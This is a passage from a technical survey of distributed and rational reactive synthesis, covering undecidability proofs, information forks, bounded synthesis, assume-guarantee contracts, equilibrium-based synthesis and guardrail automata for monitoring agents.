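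The proof turns any Turing machine M, a simple model of a computer with an unlimited tape, into a specification. A configuration of M is a string of symbols that records the contents of the tape, the position of the read/write head and M's internal state at one point in the computation. The specification should force each agent to wait for a start signal from the environment and then write out M's configurations in order, one symbol per step.

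LTL can't express this directly for one agent, because corresponding symbols in two successive configurations may be arbitrarily far apart in the agent's output. But it can compare symbols that the two agents write at about the same time. The specification therefore makes two demands:

- After its start signal, each agent writes M's first configuration, then the second, and then some sequence of well-formed configurations.
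- If the agents begin to write two configurations at the same moment and one is the successor of the other, then the next configurations they write must be related in the same way.

One step of M changes only a few symbols near the head, so an LTL formula can check the second demand symbol by symbol.

Suppose the environment starts agent 1 first, and starts agent 2 after exactly the time it takes to write the first configuration, C₁:

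| Agent 1 writes | Agent 2 writes |
|---|---|
| C₁ | nothing yet |
| C₂ | C₁ |
| must write C₃ | C₂ |

In the second row, agent 1's configuration is the successor of agent 2's. Agent 2 has to write C₂ next, so agent 1 has to write its successor, C₃. A configuration may be one symbol longer than the one before it, and the formula allows for this shift. Agent 1 doesn't know when agent 2 started, so it must write C₃ at this point in every run. By the same argument, agent 2 must write C₃ after C₂. A start signal delayed by the length of C₂ then forces both agents to write C₄, and so on. Only one pair of strategies satisfies the specification, and with these strategies both agents write M's whole computation.

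Finally, the specification requires each agent to output the symbol for M's halting state again and again. If M halts, two finite-state programs can write out the finite computation and then repeat this symbol forever. If M never halts, no programs can satisfy the specification. An algorithm that decided realisability would therefore decide the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

The proof depends on neither agent seeing the other's start signal. If agent 1 could see b, it would know when the formula was about to compare the two outputs, and could write the correct configuration only then. Finkbeiner and Schewe prove that the problem remains undecidable even if the agents can read each other's outputs. The environment can give each agent a secret key and the specification can require encrypted output, so reading the output doesn't reveal the start signal.

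### Information forks

Finkbeiner and Schewe showed that distributed synthesis is decidable for an architecture if and only if the architecture has no information fork. An information fork consists of two agents with unknown programs, each of which can receive information from the environment that the other can't deduce. More precisely, information can travel from the environment towards both agents through variables that neither of them reads, and the last link to each agent carries a variable that the other doesn't read. An algorithm can check for information forks in time O(n²·v) for n agents and v variables.

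A0 has a fork. If agent 2 could also read a, the fork would disappear, because agent 2 would then know everything agent 1 receives. A ring of five agents that pass messages in both directions also has a fork, since the environment can reach two agents on the far side by different routes. Holding the program of either agent fixed removes this fork. Finkbeiner and Schewe expect fixed programs to be common in maintenance, where engineers replace a few components and leave the rest as they are.

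The standard example of an architecture without a fork is a pipeline. Only the first agent receives input from the environment, and each agent sends messages only to the next. The first agent can therefore predict what all the others will receive and do. The agents in any architecture without a fork can similarly be ranked from best to worst informed, possibly with ties.

The synthesis algorithm uses this ordering. It merges agents that have the same information, and deletes links from less informed to better informed agents, which can work out those messages themselves. It then eliminates the agents one at a time, starting with the best informed. At each elimination it builds an automaton that accepts the remaining agents' strategies if the eliminated agent has a suitable strategy to go with them. When one agent is left, the problem is ordinary synthesis. The algorithm solves it, then works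 backwards to recover programs for the other agents.

Each elimination can make the automaton exponentially larger. For specifications in a logic called the μ-calculus, the running time with n agents is a tower of n exponentials. A tower of three exponentials on the number 4 is 2^65536, which has almost 20,000 digits. Pnueli and Rosner had already shown that synthesis for hierarchical architectures takes nonelementary time, meaning that no tower of fixed height bounds the running time for all of them.

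A single agent that observes only part of its environment can't form a fork, so the difficulty comes from agents having incomparable information, not from partial observation alone. *Distributed PROMPT-LTL Synthesis* (2015) proves that the criterion still holds for an extension of LTL that can require an event to happen within some fixed number of steps.

However, the criterion assumes that any LTL specification is allowed and that the agents' programs may differ freely. According to *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017), requiring the agents to be symmetric makes the problem undecidable even for some architectures without a fork. By contrast, the problem is decidable on all architectures when specifications are restricted to the fragment of LTL in *Distributed Synthesis* (2013). This fragment excludes the operator X and allows safety assumptions, together with guarantees that are each a safety, reachability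 or liveness condition. The problem is then NEXPTIME-complete, so a nondeterministic algorithm can solve it in singly exponential time.

The timing of communication matters as well. The results above are about agents that act in lockstep. In some asynchronous models, agents exchange their complete histories whenever they synchronise. *Distributed synthesis for acyclic architectures* (2014) proves that synthesis in such a model is decidable when the communication links form a tree, even if every agent receives input from the environment. The complexity is k-fold exponential for a tree of depth k, so it is singly exponential for a server whose clients don't talk to each other.

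### Tape cells in different histories

The same obstacle makes ATL model checking undecidable for agents with incomplete information and perfect memory. Alur and his co-authors announced this on the basis of unpublished work by Yannakakis, and many papers repeated it before Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, published a formal proof. They convert a Turing machine M into a model with three agents in which

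⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ok

is true exactly when M never halts.

In this proof, Agent 3's choices produce many possible histories of the same length, and each history represents one cell of M's tape or a separator between two cells. All the histories of a given length together represent one configuration. Only one of them occurs in any run, so no run writes out a configuration cell by cell.

Suppose M is about to move its head right. In the history that represents the cell under the head, agent 1 can keep "ok" true only by taking the action for this move. The history for the separator to the right looks the same to agent 1, so under a uniform strategy it must take the same action there. This action leads to a state in which agent 2 must also take the action for the move. The histories for the separator and the next cell look the same to agent 2, so it takes the same action in the next cell's history,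 and the head arrives at that cell. For a move to the left, the agents swap roles.

The strategies that carry out this simulation are primitive recursive, so a program can compute them using only loops whose number of repetitions is known before they start. Dima and Ţiplea conclude that the undecidability is mainly due to what the agents can't observe. In Rabin's game, by contrast, player 2 sees everything but has no computable winning strategy.

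Ordering the agents by information helps here too. In *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) prove a theorem that transfers decidability results from games with incomplete information to ATL\*. The theorem applies in particular to games with hierarchical observation, where each agent sees at least as much as the next.

### Unreliable messages

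An architecture fixes in advance which messages arrive, but a real network may lose some, so which agent is better informed can change during a run. *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (2015) shows that synthesis can remain possible despite such changes, as long as the agents can always be ordered by how much they know.

Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries*, study two agents that send each other messages in rounds. Every message contains everything its sender knows, and at least one of the two messages arrives in each round. Synthesis from LTL specifications is still undecidable. A sender may not know whether its latest message arrived, and this uncertainty is enough to prove undecidability even if the agents have no separate inputs.

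In each round, either one message arrives, or the other, or both, so there are 3^r possible delivery patterns after r rounds. The patterns form a chain in which any two neighbours look the same to one of the agents. As in Dima and Ţiplea's proof, the specification can use such a chain to store data that no single run contains. It simulates a two-counter machine and represents a counter value c by marking a fraction 3^−c of the patterns.

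Bollig and colleagues also determine which restrictions on message loss make synthesis decidable, among those that a finite automaton can describe. They map each infinite delivery pattern to a number between 0 and 1. Synthesis is decidable exactly when the numbers for the permitted patterns form a nowhere dense set, which means that every interval contains a smaller interval with none of these numbers in it. For the network, this means that there is no moment after which every finite sequence of deliveries is possible.

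This condition is equivalent to one from distributed computing. In the consensus problem, the agents must agree on a value that one of them received as input. Synthesis is decidable exactly when the agents can solve this problem repeatedly, each time within a fixed number of rounds. For example, if only agent 1's messages ever arrive, agent 2 can always adopt agent 1's value. In the decidable cases, the algorithm also constructs the two programs. A computer has checked versions of the main theorems' proofs.

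Bollig and colleagues compare their theorem with a 2022 result about agents that receive acknowledgements, meaning that they immediately learn which messages arrived. For these agents, synthesis is decidable exactly when the number of consecutive rounds in which no message arrives is limited. A network that delivers at least one message per round meets this condition, so acknowledgements make synthesis decidable for a network where it would otherwise be undecidable.

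### Solutions can be checked, but their absence can't always be detected

Even when synthesis is undecidable, a model checker can verify a proposed solution made up of finite-state programs, because the programs running together form one finite-state system. That system may be large, since its number of states can be the product of the numbers of states in the separate programs.

The crude search through all finite-state machines therefore also works here, with combinations of programs as the candidates, and finds a finite-state solution whenever one exists. Finkbeiner and Schewe point out that the search doesn't have to list programs for all the agents. Once the search has fixed the programs of enough agents to remove every information fork, their algorithm can construct the rest or determine that none exist for that choice.

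But no procedure can always detect that a specification has no solution. If one existed, we could run it alongside the search to decide whether any given specification has a solution, which is undecidable. For the same reason, no computable formula can bound the size of the smallest solution. The agents in A0 have to write out M's computation until it halts, and that computation may be enormously long even if M's description is short.

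A search that has run for a month without success is therefore weak evidence that a specification is unrealisable. Engineers can sometimes prove unrealisability in other ways. They can run ordinary synthesis for a central controller that sees everything. If no such controller can satisfy the specification, synthesis returns a counterstrategy, and separate agents can't satisfy the specification either. Engineers may also find a few runs that look the same to some agent but require different actions from it, as in the example with the two bits. Neither method works for every unrealisable specification.

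The search also depends on the restriction to finite-state programs. In Dima and Ţiplea's construction, agents 1 and 2 succeed when M runs forever, and no procedure can confirm this for every machine that runs forever. So if strategies may use unlimited memory, it can be impossible to confirm that a winning one exists. Failure is easier to confirm in this case, because the goal is for "ok" to always be true. If all joint strategies fail, they all fail within some common number of steps, and the agents can act in only finitely many ways during those steps. For goals of this kind, an engineer can search for finite-state programs and for a proof of failure at the same time. Both searches run forever only if the agents have a winning strategy but no finite-state one.

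### Bounded synthesis

Bounded synthesis, which Finkbeiner and Schewe introduced for architectures outside the decidable classes, organises the search for small programs more efficiently. Instead of listing the programs, it describes a correct solution of a given size by logical constraints and passes them to a solver. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) describes the main steps, and *Parameterized Synthesis* (2014) adds the one that separates the agents:

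1. Translate the negation of the specification, ¬φ, into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, as in model checking. This avoids determinisation.
2. Choose a number of states for the system, and treat its transitions and outputs as unknown functions.
3. Add an unknown ranking function, which assigns a number to each pair of an automaton state and a system state that can occur together. Along every transition, the number must not increase, and it must decrease whenever the automaton enters an accepting state.
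4. Add constraints that make each agent's behaviour depend only on its own inputs.
5. Ask an SMT solver, a program that searches for functions satisfying logical constraints, to find all the unknown functions. If it succeeds, they describe the programs. If there are no such functions, increase the number of states and try again.

The ranking function rules out violations of the specification. A violation would be a loop that passes through an accepting state, and the function's value would have to be lower at the end of the loop than at the start. This is impossible because the loop starts and ends in the same pair of states.

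This method works for every architecture, and *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) describes it as particularly suitable for finding small implementations. If the solver finds no functions, that proves only that no solution of the chosen size exists. For the opening specification G (y₁ ↔ x₂), the method would rule out one state, then two, then three, without ever finishing, although comparing two runs immediately shows that no solution of any size exists.

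In *Bounded Synthesis of Synchronized Distributed Models from Lightweight Specifications*, Castro, Putruele and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to asynchronous agents that share memory and use locks. A designer describes each agent's actions by what must be true before and after them, and states a global requirement in LTL without the "next" operator X. Their tool enumerates programs, up to a size limit, that satisfy the local descriptions, and a model checker tests each combination against the global requirement.

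The example is a classic problem in which philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs two forks to eat. With three philosophers, the tool's first candidate program may have everyone take the right fork first. The model checker finds a run in which all three get hungry and take their right forks, and nobody can continue. The tool then adds a constraint that at least one philosopher must not take the right fork immediately after getting hungry. If philosopher 0 takes the left fork first, the deadlock disappears.

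Checking every combination is complete up to the size limit, but the number of candidates grows exponentially. The improved algorithm of Castro and colleagues therefore collects batches of counterexamples and uses them to exclude many candidates at once. Any solution it returns is still correct, but depending on the choice of batches, it may miss solutions within the size limit. A failed search therefore may not show that no such solution exists.

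### Dividing the specification among the agents

The other main approach is to give each agent its own specification and construct its program separately. An agent usually depends on what the others do, so its specification is a contract (A, G). If the rest of the system satisfies the assumption A, the agent must satisfy the guarantee G.

*Compositional Reactive Synthesis for Multi-Agent Systems* (Moarref, 2016) illustrates the method with two vehicles that must both cross an intersection without colliding. The method first splits the global specification between the vehicles. Vehicle 1 must eventually cross, and vehicle 2 must eventually cross and avoid vehicle 1. The first specification is realisable because vehicle 1 can keep driving. The second is not, because vehicle 1 might stop in the intersection forever.

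Each part is a synthesis problem for one agent, so vehicle 2's unrealisable specification has a counterstrategy, in which vehicle 1 blocks the way. The algorithm derives a further assumption from this counterstrategy, that vehicle 1 always eventually leaves the intersection, and checks that vehicle 1 can guarantee it. This assumption makes vehicle 2's specification realisable as well. In general, the algorithm repeats these steps until both specifications are realisable. Under certain conditions, the two programs together then satisfy the global specification.

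One danger is circular reasoning. Suppose vehicle 1 guarantees that it will leave the intersection if vehicle 2 eventually moves, and vehicle 2 guarantees that it will move if vehicle 1 eventually leaves. Both vehicles can then stand still forever without violating either contract.

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the definitions needed to check a division. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. The composition of several contracts is the strongest contract that a system must satisfy if each component satisfies its own. A division is therefore safe if the composition of the agents' contracts refines the contract for the whole system. If the goal is for both vehicles to move, the two circular contracts fail this test, because their composition guarantees only that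 both move or neither does.

Dividing the specification replaces one large problem with several smaller ones, but a poor division may give one agent an impossible task even though the global specification is realisable. In *Semi-Automatic Distributed Synthesis*, Finkbeiner and Schewe leave the division to a person, who must strengthen the specification into a conjunction of parts that individual agents can guarantee. An algorithm checks everything else. Their rule is complete, so every realisable specification has a suitable division. But since distributed synthesis is undecidable, no algorithm can always determine whether such a division exists.

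Tools can help designers work out what a missing component has to do. In *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) compute compositions and quotients of contracts whose assumptions and guarantees have the form used in GR(1) specifications. The quotient of a system's contract by an existing component's contract is the least demanding contract for the missing component that makes the whole system work.

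They test this on a model of automatic emergency braking, in which a supervisor sends speed commands to a vehicle. The vehicle's next speed, in metres per second, must be no more than the distance to the obstacle, in metres, minus one. Its actual speed can differ from the command by up to 0.5 metres per second. At a distance of 5 metres, the speed may be at most 4, so a command of at most 3.5 is sufficient.

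The model also includes an "urgent" and a "warning" condition, which prevent the car from moving normally. An earlier case study assumed that each condition was absent infinitely often. But the two conditions could then alternate forever, so the car might never move. Narter and colleagues assume instead that both are absent at the same time infinitely often.

To obtain a contract for the whole system, a tool must eliminate the variables that only connect the components, such as the speed commands. The exact result may not be expressible in GR(1) form, so Narter and colleagues compute a conservative approximation, which may assume more about the environment than necessary or guarantee less than the components deliver. The approximation is again a GR(1) contract, so designers can use it in the next composition.

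## Agents with aims of their own

In distributed synthesis, the designer writes the programs of all the agents and treats everything else as an opponent. A server's clients fit neither role, because other people write their programs and each client wants its own requests granted rather than wanting the server to fail. If the designer treats the clients as hostile, the server's specification may be unrealisable only because of that assumption. If the designer treats them as components, the algorithm constructs programs that their owners have no reason to run.

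### Recommending an equilibrium

Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009), in *Rational Synthesis*, give the example of a file-sharing network with two peers, 0 and 1. At every step, peer i decides whether to upload (uᵢ) and whether to try to download (dᵢ). Its goal is to download infinitely often while the other peer is uploading:

G F (dᵢ ∧ u₁₋ᵢ).

The designer programs only peer 0. In ordinary synthesis, peer 0's goal is unrealisable because peer 1 may never upload. But peer 1 also has the goal of downloading files, so peer 0 can play tit for tat. It uploads at the first step, and from then on uploads exactly when peer 1 uploaded one step earlier. Peer 1 then achieves its goal only if it uploads infinitely often. If peer 0 also tries to download at every step, peer 0 achieves its goal whenever peer 1 does.

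Fisman and her co-authors call the general problem rational synthesis. The input consists of LTL goals φ₀ for the system and φ₁, ..., φₙ for the other agents, a division of the signals among them, and a definition of equilibrium. The output is a strategy π₀ for the system together with recommended strategies π₁, ..., πₙ for the others, such that:

- if everybody follows these strategies, the resulting trace satisfies φ₀;
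- π₁, ..., πₙ form an equilibrium of the game that remains once the system follows π₀.

The system's strategy doesn't have to be part of the equilibrium, because the designer controls the system and can make it follow π₀. Each goal either holds or fails, so another agent gains by deviating only if its goal fails under the recommendation and would hold if it switched strategies.

Ordinary synthesis is the special case with one other agent, whose goal is ¬φ₀. That agent accepts a recommendation that satisfies φ₀ only if it cannot violate φ₀, so π₀ must be a winning strategy.

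The definition of equilibrium matters because a Nash equilibrium may rest on a threat that no rational agent would carry out. In the ultimatum game, player 1 demands a share of a prize and player 2 accepts or rejects. If player 2 rejects, both get nothing. "Demand everything" and "always reject" form a Nash equilibrium, because neither player gains by deviating alone. But if player 1 demanded slightly less, player 2 would lose by rejecting. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium after every history, including those the strategies never produce. A designer can also ask for dominant strategies, which serve an agent's goal at least as well as any alternative whatever the others do, but many games have none. Fisman and colleagues prove that rational synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete for all three concepts, as is ordinary LTL synthesis.

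### What an agent needs to be told

A designer who knows only that a suitable equilibrium exists has no strategies to recommend to the agents. Even knowing the trace that the equilibrium produces would not be enough. For example, two peers upload at every step whether both play tit for tat or both upload unconditionally. The two profiles differ only in what a peer does after the other stops uploading. A peer deciding whether to follow the recommendation needs to know this to work out what it would get by deviating.

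The agents also have to follow the same equilibrium. If they follow parts of different equilibria, they may all fail, like the two robots at the carriage. A proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't specify which one to follow.

Fisman and colleagues compare a recommended profile to a standard published by a body such as the IEEE, the engineering association. A programmer who implements the standard expects to interact with other programs that implement it. If the standard is an equilibrium, the programmer has no reason to depart from it. But a standard has to spell out the protocol. Their algorithm can supply that protocol because it builds an automaton that accepts descriptions of suitable profiles, each of which contains a strategy for every agent.

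Agents can check such a profile without trusting the designer. If the strategies are finite-state programs, the expected trace shows which agents achieve their goals, and these agents cannot gain by deviating. For each remaining agent, a model checker can hold the other agents' programs fixed and verify that no behaviour of that agent would achieve its goal.

### Equilibria that nobody recommended

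Rational agents may still ignore the recommendation if another equilibrium serves them equally well, and sometimes the designer has no way of communicating with them. Suppose peer 0 uploads and tries to download at every step, and the designer recommends the same to peer 1. This is a correct solution to rational synthesis, since both peers achieve their goals. However, peer 1 could also achieve its goal without ever uploading, and peer 0 would then get nothing. Tit for tat prevents this. Peer 1 can achieve its goal against it, but only by uploading infinitely often, so it uploads infinitely often in every equilibrium.

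Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016), in *Synthesis with rational environments*, therefore define a stronger problem, now usually called non-cooperative rational synthesis. The output is a strategy for the system alone, and φ₀ must hold in every equilibrium that the other agents could reach once the system follows it. In the notation of Strategy Logic, let Eq(y) mean that y₁, ..., yₙ form an equilibrium when the system follows y₀, and evaluate φ₀ on the trace that all these strategies produce together. The two problems are then:

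- cooperative: ∃y₀ ∃y₁ ... ∃yₙ (Eq(y) ∧ φ₀)
- non-cooperative: ∃y₀ ∀y₁ ... ∀yₙ (Eq(y) → φ₀)

A small game from the same paper shows how they differ. Agent 1 controls the signals p and q, agent 2 controls r and s, and the system controls t. The signals p and q can represent agent 1 delivering its data in format A or format B, and r and s can represent the same for agent 2. Each agent wants to deliver in either format, so the goals are F p ∨ F q and F r ∨ F s. The system needs both deliveries in format A and must also set t, so φ₀ is F p ∧ F r ∧ F t.

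The cooperative problem has a solution, in which the designer recommends format A to both agents and the system eventually sets t. Both agents achieve their goals, so neither has a reason to deviate. But both also achieve their goals if they use only format B, which is an equilibrium whatever the system does and which violates φ₀. The non-cooperative problem therefore has no solution. It would have one if each agent wanted format A specifically:

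| Goals of the other agents | Ordinary synthesis | Cooperative | Non-cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| F p ∨ F q and F r ∨ F s | no | yes | no |
| F p and F r | no | yes | yes |

The system in this game can't influence the agents. A system that can reward and punish them has more options. In another example from Kupferman and her co-authors, the system is a server that decides at each step which of two agents may download. The server's goal is to let an agent download only if the other agent uploaded one step earlier, and to have both agents upload infinitely often. Each agent's goal is to download infinitely often. If the server permits every download that its rule allows, the agents are in equilibrium when both play tit for tat. They are also in equilibrium when neither ever uploads, because an agent that started uploading alone still couldn't download.

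Kupferman and colleagues conclude that the non-cooperative problem has no solution here, but their argument covers only this one strategy for the server. The server can succeed with another strategy, which lets both agents download as long as both upload at every step. At the first step where an agent fails to upload, the server permanently blocks every agent that failed and permanently allows any agent that did upload to download. Each agent can secure its goal by always uploading, so both achieve their goals in every equilibrium. Both can achieve them only if neither ever fails to upload, in which case the server keeps its rule.

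The server's strategy works because it would break the server's own rule in a situation that rational agents never bring about. If an agent brings that situation about by mistake, the server does break the rule. If the rule is a physical constraint, because there is nothing to download unless somebody uploads, the server cannot break it. Never uploading is then an equilibrium whatever the server does, and the negative answer is correct.

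Even then the two agents would both gain by starting to upload together. Nash equilibrium doesn't rule this out because its definition covers only deviations by a single agent. Kupferman and her co-authors also treat equilibria that withstand deviations by groups of a given size. If the designer can assume that the two agents can coordinate, the outcome without uploads is no longer an equilibrium, and the server that permits every download its rule allows solves the non-cooperative problem. Choosing an equilibrium concept therefore means making an assumption about the agents, and the designer needs evidence for that assumption.

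Kupferman and colleagues prove that the non-cooperative problem is also 2EXPTIME-complete. For simpler goals, *The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games* (Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard, 2017) solves it with a game between a Constructor, who proposes the system's actions, and a Spoiler, who chooses the other agents' actions. If Spoiler produces a trace that violates φ₀, Constructor can still win by showing that some agent would have done better by deviating, so the trace doesn't come from an equilibrium. For goals such as reaching a set of states or visiting it infinitely often, the problem is in PSPACE, and it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed.

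Quantifying over all equilibria can be much harder when agents have preferences among many outcomes. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (2026) considers agents whose preferences a finite automaton can decide by reading two traces side by side. It proves that for these agents the cooperative problem is PSPACE-complete and the non-cooperative one is undecidable, even with a system and a single other agent. When agents observe different things, the difficulties of distributed synthesis are added. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) extends both problems to this setting and solves them when the agents can be ordered by how much they observe.

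### Verifying a system of rational agents

Rational verification is the problem of deciding whether a temporal property holds in some or in all equilibria of a given system. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) motivates it with systems that combine ordinary reactive code with autonomous robots and human users. Ordinary model checking of such a system covers every behaviour of the robots and users, including behaviour that defeats their own purposes.

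*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes EVE, a tool that takes a model of the system, an LTL goal for each agent and an LTL claim. EVE checks whether the claim holds in some Nash equilibrium, or in every one. It can also determine whether the system has any equilibrium, and construct strategies for the agents.

*The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives* (2024) uses the term "rational verification" for checking whether a given strategy π₀ of the system solves the non-cooperative problem, that is, whether φ₀ holds in all equilibria of the game that remains once π₀ is fixed. Rational verification thus relates to non-cooperative rational synthesis as model checking does to ordinary synthesis.

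A claim about all equilibria is automatically true if there are none. Suppose agent 1 wants p and r to be equal at the first step, and agent 2, who controls r, wants them to differ. For any pair of deterministic strategies, one agent's goal fails and that agent would gain by changing its signal, so there is no equilibrium. (Nash's existence theorem doesn't apply, because it allows agents to randomise.) Every system strategy therefore counts as a solution to the non-cooperative problem, even if φ₀ is a contradiction. A designer should also check that at least one equilibrium exists once the system follows π₀.

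Rational verification can be decidable in settings where it is not known whether rational synthesis is. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) considers agents that each try to maximise the long-run average of a numerical reward. A path can come from an equilibrium if it gives every agent at least as much as the others could limit that agent to after it deviated. An algorithm can therefore look for a single path that meets these thresholds and satisfies the LTL property being checked. Deciding whether some equilibrium satisfies the property is PSPACE-complete. According to *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026), it is still open whether rational synthesis is decidable for such rewards.

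### Assuming what peers can enforce

To reason about equilibria, a designer has to consider how each agent responds to the strategies of all the others. Aminof and colleagues (2025) avoid this by having one agent, the protagonist, assume that each peer follows some strategy that enforces the goal the protagonist ascribes to it. Such a strategy must achieve that goal whatever the other agents do, as long as the world they share behaves as specified. The peers don't need to know the protagonist's goal or each other's.

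The assumption makes sense only if each peer can enforce its goal. The two file-sharing peers can't, because neither can make the other upload. The protagonist would then ascribe an empty set of strategies to its peer, and any program would trivially succeed. Aminof and his co-authors therefore require the ascribed goals to be enforceable. Their method suits peers that can achieve their goals without help, while an equilibrium can also describe agents that depend on one another.

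It is tempting to write the assumption as an implication, "if the peers' goals hold, then the protagonist's goal holds", and run ordinary synthesis on it. This can give the wrong answer. Suppose robot 1 controls the front door of a building and robot 2 the back door. Robot 1's goal is for at least one door to be locked at the first step, and robot 2 has no goal. The protagonist, who controls neither door, needs the front door to be locked at that step. Robot 1 can't rely on robot 2, so it can enforce its goal only by locking the front door. The protagonist will therefore succeed whatever it does. But the implication

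(front ∨ back) → front

is unrealisable, because the protagonist can't prevent a trace in which only the back door is locked. On that trace robot 1 achieves its goal by luck, and no strategy that enforces the goal could have produced it.

The correct formulation considers only traces that the assumed strategies can produce. Let Θ be an assumption that gives a set of possible strategies for each of the other agents, and let Cns(Θ) be the set of traces consistent with some choice of strategies from these sets. Aminof and colleagues prove the following lemma:

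A strategy σ enforces φ under the assumption Θ if and only if σ enforces "Cns(Θ) → φ" with no assumption.

Suppose σ enforces φ under Θ, and take any trace that σ can produce. If the trace is in Cns(Θ), σ and some choice of strategies from Θ together produce it, so it satisfies φ. If it isn't in Cns(Θ), the implication holds because its first part is false. Conversely, suppose σ enforces the implication, and let the other agents follow any strategies from Θ. The resulting trace is in Cns(Θ), so it satisfies φ.

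In the example, Cns(Θ) consists of the traces in which the front door is locked at the first step, and the implication is trivially true. Cns(Θ) combines the traces of all the assumed strategies without recording which strategy produced which trace, but the lemma still holds because φ applies to one trace at a time.

If the environment is a single opponent, the plain implication is realisable exactly when the protagonist has a suitable strategy under the assumption. Even in this case, the implication excludes some strategies that would work.

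To use the lemma, an algorithm has to compute the traces consistent with a peer's possible strategies. A trace is consistent with some strategy that enforces ψ exactly when the trace satisfies ψ and the peer could still have enforced ψ after every finite prefix. The algorithm builds a deterministic automaton for ψ and solves a game from each state to find where the peer can still win. It then redirects the remaining states to a rejecting state. This hardly changes the size of the automaton, which is why synthesis under these assumptions is no harder than ordinary LTL synthesis.

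### Permitted strategies for agents that nobody can inspect

All of these synthesis methods construct a strategy for at least one agent. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis*, published in 2026, consider a manager who may be unable to construct or inspect any of the agents' strategies, for example because the agents use machine learning. The manager gives each agent a task and some information about the others, but an agent may end up pursuing a slightly different goal because of its own biases. The manager therefore specifies a whole set of strategies that the agent may choose from. There are two kinds of expression for such sets:

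- Enforceᵥ(φ) contains every strategy with which agent v enforces φ whatever the others do.
- Enforceᵥ(φ, Θ) contains every strategy with which v enforces φ provided that the others choose their strategies from the sets in Θ.

The sets in Θ are themselves given by such expressions, so an agent can have assumptions about another agent's assumptions.

Suppose that at each step a traffic light turns green for exactly one of two vehicles, and then both vehicles decide at the same time whether to be in the intersection. The manager permits vehicle 2 to enter only on green, and requires vehicle 1 to avoid collisions on the assumption that vehicle 2 obeys the light:

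- α₂ = Enforce₂(G (in2 → green2))
- α₁ = Enforce₁(G ¬(in1 ∧ in2), Θ₁), where Θ₁ gives α₂ for vehicle 2 and all strategies for the light.

As long as vehicle 2 obeys the light, these expressions let vehicle 1 enter on green but not on red, when vehicle 2 might enter.

No expression may occur inside its own assumption, so the manager can't write that two agents each rely on the other's actual set of strategies. Aminof and colleagues explain that allowing this would require finding a pair of sets, each containing exactly the strategies that succeed against every strategy in the other. Enlarging one set gives the other agent more strategies to succeed against and can shrink its set, so repeated calculation may not converge. For the two file-sharing peers, starting with all strategies gives two empty sets, since neither peer can enforce its goal against every strategy of the other. Recalculating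 from the empty sets gives all strategies again, because every strategy succeeds when there are none to oppose it.

When solutions exist, there may be several, and the agents have to agree on one. Aminof and his co-authors ask why agents that can do this wouldn't agree on a single cooperative profile instead, such as a Nash equilibrium. So two agents that reason about each other's reasoning still need a recommendation.

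### Verifying the whole space and watching the run

For the expressions they allow, Aminof and colleagues solve four problems:

| Problem | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Realisability | αᵥ | whether αᵥ contains any strategy |
| Synthesis | αᵥ | a finite-state strategy from αᵥ, if there is one |
| Model checking | an expression for every agent, and a property φ | whether φ holds whichever permitted strategies the agents choose |
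| Guardrail | αᵥ | an automaton that detects when agent v has left αᵥ |

The solutions to all four problems use the lemma. The algorithm works from the innermost assumptions outwards, replacing each with a set of traces. This produces a deterministic automaton that accepts exactly the traces consistent with some strategy in αᵥ, so αᵥ contains a strategy if the automaton accepts any trace. Model checking combines the automata of all the agents with one for ¬φ, and checks that no trace is accepted by all of them. Synthesis takes doubly exponential time, and the decision versions of the other three problems are 2EXPTIME-complete, even with only two agents. Arbitrarily deep nesting of assumptions therefore doesn't raise the complexity above that of ordinary LTL synthesis.

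In the traffic example, model checking confirms that the vehicles never collide. If the manager knows that vehicle 2 tends to ignore the light, they describe vehicle 2 by the set of all strategies but leave vehicle 1's assumption unchanged, because vehicle 1 still relies on the light. Model checking then finds a collision in which vehicle 1 enters on green just as vehicle 2 enters.

Realisability is worth checking first. If some agent's set is empty, no trace is possible and every property holds trivially.

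This kind of verification can replace an explicit strategy only in part. With a synthesised controller, a model checker examines the one program that will run, but here it must examine every strategy the manager permits, so it may reject a system because of strategies the agents would never use. The manager can narrow the sets of permitted strategies so that verification succeeds, but a real agent is then more likely to use a strategy outside them, in which case the proof no longer applies to the system.

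The guardrail automaton addresses this risk by reading each complete round of actions and raising an alarm as soon as no strategy in αᵥ could have produced agent v's behaviour so far. When it does, v's last move caused the violation, because some permitted strategy still fitted the history before that round. If vehicle 1 enters on red while vehicle 2 stays away, vehicle 1's guardrail raises an alarm even though there has been no collision. If the vehicles collide while the light is green for vehicle 1, only vehicle 2's guardrail raises an alarm.

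After such a collision, however, vehicle 1's guardrail no longer responds to anything vehicle 1 does. Its specification applies only if vehicle 2 obeys the light, so it no longer restricts vehicle 1 once vehicle 2 has broken that assumption. A manager who wants vehicle 1 to keep stopping at red lights has to require this separately.

Guardrails also can't detect that an agent will never do something it must eventually do, because the agent could still do it later. For the same reason, no finite part of a trace can show that the arbiter neglects a client. If the manager instead sets a deadline of ten rounds, the guardrail can report a failure after the tenth.

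## Proposing a strategy and checking it

A model checker can verify an explicit program no matter what produced it, so synthesis can also work by guessing. A proposer suggests a program, and the model checker determines whether it satisfies the specification. The proposer can be an untrusted search algorithm or language model.

Büchi and Landweber's crude search already works like this, but it proposes machines in an order that doesn't depend on the specification. Three 2026 studies instead use language models to propose candidates, in the hope of finding a good one early.

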